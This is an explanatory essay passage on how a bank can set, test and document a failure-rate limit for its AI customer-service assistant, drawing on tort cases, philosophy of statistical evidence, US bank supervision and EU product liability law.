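A low rate also doesn't cancel the claims of people who are harmed. The rate helps determine whether a product may be sold, but compensation for the people it injures falls under separate rules. The US has a fund that compensates people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. Under US product law, if a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer is generally liable even if it took every possible care.

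### What a rate commits the bank to

A bank that promises only a "reliable" assistant can defend that word after any number of bad replies. It is easier to show that the bank has broken a promise about the failure rate. Suppose the bank promises a rate of at most 1%, has staff grade 1,000 randomly chosen replies a month, and agrees in advance that 18 or more failures will count as a breach. An assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 1.4% chance of being counted in breach in a given month. The chance is over 99% for an assistant that fails 3% of the time, but only about 70% for one that fails 2% of the time, so the bank might need a second month to catch the latter.

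The bank can also attach a separate duty to each decision that contributed to the rate, so that someone can be at fault even when no single person caused the bad reply.

| What the duty covers | Who owes it | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | The executive who approved it | Accepting harm that a cheap precaution would prevent |
| The test | The validator | Changing the rule after seeing the results, or leaving out failed attempts |
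| Disclosure | The bank | Hiding a later alarm, or advertising the assistant as error-free |
| The remedy | The bank | Refusing to compensate a customer who was misled |

Financial auditors work under duties of this kind. They check samples of a company's transactions and give "reasonable assurance" that its accounts contain no serious errors. An error that turns up later does not by itself show that the auditor was negligent, because auditors are judged on whether they followed professional standards. This is why their working papers matter so much. A validator could sign an acceptance result on similar terms.

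Knowing the failure rate also helps the bank budget for compensation. If the assistant fails 0.45% of the time, it writes about nine bad replies a month. If one in ten of those costs a customer $400, compensation averages about $360 a month, and the bank could easily set that aside. Insurance may be harder to arrange. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, reports that US insurers can now use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. It adds that AI vendors' contracts cap the vendors' liability at 12 months of fees, so a bank may have to bear most of a large loss itself.

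### What a rate leaves out

The customer who lost $400 wants to know what went wrong in their own case, and they can't learn that from a test of 2,000 other replies. Similarly, US law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give that person the specific reasons, or tell them how to get those reasons, even if the lender's decisions are accurate on average.

A company may be liable for a chatbot's wrong answer even if the chatbot is usually right. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal based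 its decision on the answer Moffatt received, not on how often the chatbot was right.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company with a sound acceptance test might therefore have had a better defence. It's hard to say how much better, because the airline told the tribunal very little about its chatbot, and decisions of this tribunal don't bind other courts.

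A good test result would not excuse the bank from taking cheap precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Adding the 120-day rule to every reply would cost almost nothing and could prevent much of the $360 in monthly losses. By Hand's standard, the bank could be negligent at a failure rate of 0.45%, even though that is below its own limit of 1%.

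An average failure rate can hide failures concentrated in one group of customers, just as it can hide failures on the fraud questions, and a small group is harder to test separately. Suppose 2% of customers write in Spanish and the assistant fails on 15% of their questions, but on only 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall failure rate is 0.4%, so the assistant would very probably pass the bank's test, but about three quarters of the bad replies would go to Spanish speakers. With only 40 Spanish questions a month, the bank would need more than seven months to collect the 299 needed for the smallest test of a 1% limit. Small groups are the hardest to protect with a rate, unless the bank pays people to write realistic test questions for them or has staff answer these customers in the meantime.

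The failure rate counts every failure equally, however much harm it causes. Suppose two assistants each write nine bad replies in 2,000. The first leaves out the deadline nine times, which costs customers $20 on average. The second leaves it out eight times, at the same average cost, and once gives a customer a fraudster's phone number, which costs that customer $30,000. Customers lose a total of $180 with the first assistant and $30,160 with the second. The bank could set a separate limit for each level of harm, as aviation does, but the limits for the worst harms may be too low to check by sampling.

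Whoever chooses the prompt population can strongly influence the result. Suppose the assistant fails on 0.1% of simple questions and 3% of complicated ones. Its failure rate is 0.68% if 80% of the test questions are simple, and 1.55% if half are. Both figures are accurate, but only the first is below the limit. A bank that wanted to pass could include many simple questions and report the result as the failure rate for "customer questions". Drawing at random from real records prevents this only if someone outside the development team can check the draw.

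If the bank set its own limit at 5%, it could mislead 100 customers a month and truthfully report that the assistant met the standard. Limits set by outsiders help, but a company can weaken them if it classifies its own failures. In its safety analysis of the 737 MAX, Boeing rated an unintended activation of the plane's automatic nose-down system in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so the official limit for catastrophic failures didn't apply. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly. The system relied on one sensor at a time, and 346 people died in two crashes.

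These objections are mostly reasons to set more limits, and to have someone other than the bank set or check them. But more limits would not satisfy the customer's claim to an answer, because even a perfect set would not explain what happened to that customer.

### Bare statistical evidence

Courts have long been reluctant to decide individual cases on rates alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off the road in Massachusetts. She couldn't identify the bus, but Rapid Transit was the only company licensed to run a bus route on that street. The court ruled that the mathematical odds weren't enough to hold the company liable.

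The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses a similar example in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). A cab drives wildly and causes an accident in a town where six out of ten cabs belong to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, and there is a 60% chance that the cab was Red Cab's. Most people still think it would be wrong to make Red Cab pay on that evidence. Thomson argues that this is because the evidence has no suitable causal connection with the accident. A witness who says the cab was red normally says so because it was red. But Red Cab's share of the town's cabs would be the same whichever cab caused the accident, so a jury that relied on it would be right only by luck.

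Critics reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that even apparently direct evidence rests on generalisations. We trust a witness who reports a colour because people in similar conditions usually see colours correctly. If witnesses are right 60% of the time, it is unclear why a jury should prefer a witness's report to a count of cabs.

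The bank's case differs from Thomson's because, if the bank kept a log of the conversation, there is no doubt about which system wrote the reply or what it said. The log is the kind of evidence Thomson wants, since it contains the wrong deadline only because the assistant gave it. The failure rate then matters for a different question, whether the bank was careful. That question is about the bank's general conduct, and a rate from a well-designed test is good evidence about it.

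Thomson's problem returns if the log is missing. Suppose the customer says that the assistant told them 60 days, and the bank answers that 99% of the assistant's replies are correct, so the customer is probably mistaken. The test result would be the same whatever the assistant had told this customer. It is also a poor guide to who is right, because people who complain aren't a random sample. Suppose 20 of 2,000 replies are wrong, and half of the customers who get them complain. If one in 200 of the customers who got correct replies also complains by mistake, there will be about ten justified complaints and ten mistaken ones, so a customer who complains has about an even chance of being right.

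David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher add an argument about incentives in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). If courts held Red Cab liable because of its market share, its drivers would have less reason to be careful, since driving carefully on any one occasion wouldn't change the verdict. The bank's incentives would be worse, because if it could defeat any undocumented complaint by quoting its failure rate, it would benefit from deleting its logs.

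Customers could also misuse rates. Suppose a bug makes 60 of 100 replies wrong one afternoon, each wrong reply costs a customer $400, and the bank can't tell who received which reply. Under the "more likely than not" rule, all 100 customers would win, including the 40 who were never misled. If only 40 replies had been wrong, no customer could win on the rate alone, and the same is true at the bank's normal failure rate of under 1%.

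If the bank paid each customer 60% of $400, or $240, it would pay the right total of $24,000, but every customer would receive the wrong amount. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar compromise in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which concerned a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. Because many companies had made the drug, the daughters often couldn't find out which one had supplied their mothers. The court allowed them to collect damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. This is a reasonable last resort when nobody can establish the facts, but a bank can cheaply avoid the problem by keeping its logs.

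### What US bank supervisors ask for

The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, assigned accountability to people. Each model had an owner in the business and an independent validator, whose criticism the guidance called "effective challenge". The guidance also called for documentation that an outsider could understand, but it did not set a maximum error rate.

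On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the principles of validation and monitoring but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance therefore doesn't cover the bank's assistant. It sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it.

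The agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". Two months later, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described it as planned. It is not clear whether the agencies have issued it since. The request would collect comments but would not impose rules.

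American Banker's opinion piece supported the April exclusion because the rules didn't fit language models, but objected that nothing replaced them. It predicted that examiners would still ask banks how they test and challenge these systems, and asked whether banks could name the person accountable for each AI agent in their critical processes.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for technologies previously called artificial intelligence, and the framework covers ordinary uses such as customer service. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance excludes.

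The OCC's framework describes what examiners may consider. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own systems. It also reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards, so a bank cannot breach it by testing too few prompts or allowing too many failures.

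Testing and independent challenge come under "assurance", one of the framework's six pillars, which concerns evidence that a bank's controls keep working. The OCC says that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the rigour, frequency and independence of testing may also depend on how material the use is. Banks may adapt their validation work to systems that don't always give the same output, and monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This partly answers the objection about severe failures, but it is only a suggestion.

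Examiners may judge a system's risk by its possible consequences, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how advanced it is. For example, the OCC says a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By this reasoning, the bank's assistant would need stronger checks if it started rejecting disputes itself, even if its failure rate stayed the same.

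Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in October, in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks about advanced AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

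Other changes may make it harder to punish banks for poor records. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation. A few hundred dollars a month in customer losses is not a material risk to a large bank. If the bank's validation record were incomplete, an examiner might now have little basis for objecting until the losses grew much larger.

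Morrison Foerster notes that under the framework, using AI doesn't change a bank's underlying legal obligations. If consumer law entitles the customer to accurate information, they may have a claim even though the bank broke no rule about testing.

### Audits in Illinois and product liability in Europe

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, to have annual independent audits. The requirement starts in 2028. Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* the month the law was signed.

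An outside auditor reduces the problem of companies judging themselves, but these audits cover developers, not the banks that use their models. The bank's provider could pass its audit even if the bank's own instructions caused the assistant to give wrong deadlines.

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A manufacturer can't meet this test just by staying within its own failure limit, because the standard is what the public may expect. Courts consider factors such as how the product was presented, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users.

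Failure rates can still help to prove a defect. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), decided under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that any pacemaker or implanted defibrillator from a group with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective, even without proof that the particular device was faulty. The reasoning might extend to a version of a language model with a dangerously high failure rate, since every customer uses the same version. But a low rate would not protect the manufacturer in the same way, because the new directive requires courts to presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

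The directive also lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A company that deletes its logs may therefore weaken its own defence, which gives it the incentive to keep them that Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's argument requires.

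However, the customer who lost $400 would probably get nothing under this directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. The customer would have to rely on contract or consumer law instead.

The law is also unclear on when a wrong answer counts as a defect. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice ruled that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information is likewise not a product. A claimant could argue that a chatbot is software whose function is to give answers, so a wrong answer is a malfunction, but the courts have not settled this.

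### A record that others can contest

Under any of these rules, an outsider can challenge the bank's claimed failure rate only if the bank has kept the evidence behind it. The record needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, regrade the same replies or show that the bank broke its own rule.

| What to keep | What someone could then challenge |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, the assistant's instructions and its source documents | Whether customers are using the system that passed |
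| Settings, including the temperature, any seed and the full prompt template | Whether the test matched the live service |
| The test prompts, with the population, the method of drawing them and any exclusions | Whether the bank chose easy questions or left out a group |
| The grader's instructions, version and measured error rates | Whether the bank counted failures correctly |
| Every raw output, with its time and its grade | Whether another grader would reach the same total |
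| The decision rule, dated before the first run, and every earlier attempt | Whether the bank moved the limit or kept trying until it passed |
| The people who approved the threshold, ran the test and accepted the result, with any objections | Who has to explain each decision |

Suppose a consumer group's expert gets access to this record and regrades the 2,000 test replies. The bank counted nine failures, but the expert finds eight more in which the assistant gave the right deadline and then contradicted it. If the bank agrees that these are failures, the total is 17, and the bank should not have accepted the assistant because its own rule allowed at most 12. The expert can show this without waiting for more customers to lose money. If the bank disagrees about the eight replies, the two sides at least have specific texts to argue about.

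The logs of live conversations, by contrast, let the bank answer individual complaints. For each reply, the bank should keep the text, the time, the model version and the prompt as the model received it. If the weights and the seed are available, an expert can also replay the computation to check that the declared model wrote the reply. At a few kilobytes each, 2,000 replies a month take up perhaps ten megabytes. Privacy is the main difficulty, since the conversations contain financial details. The bank could give customers access only to their own conversations and let outside experts see the test set with personal details removed. It should keep the live logs at least until customers can no longer bring a claim.

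Part of the record may belong to a provider, which may not want to share it. In September 2026, US regulators asked for comments on proposed guidance about banks' relationships with such providers (Federal Reserve Board, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). Whatever the final guidance contains, the bank is in the best position to get versions, settings and notice of changes written into the contract before it signs.

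*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people with little control over an automated system can be blamed for its failures, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A junior validator who signs every release but can't stop one would be in that position. The bank should therefore have the threshold signed by an executive who can pay for precautions and compensation, and the test result signed by a validator who can block the launch. The record should also name someone who can switch the assistant off at short notice.
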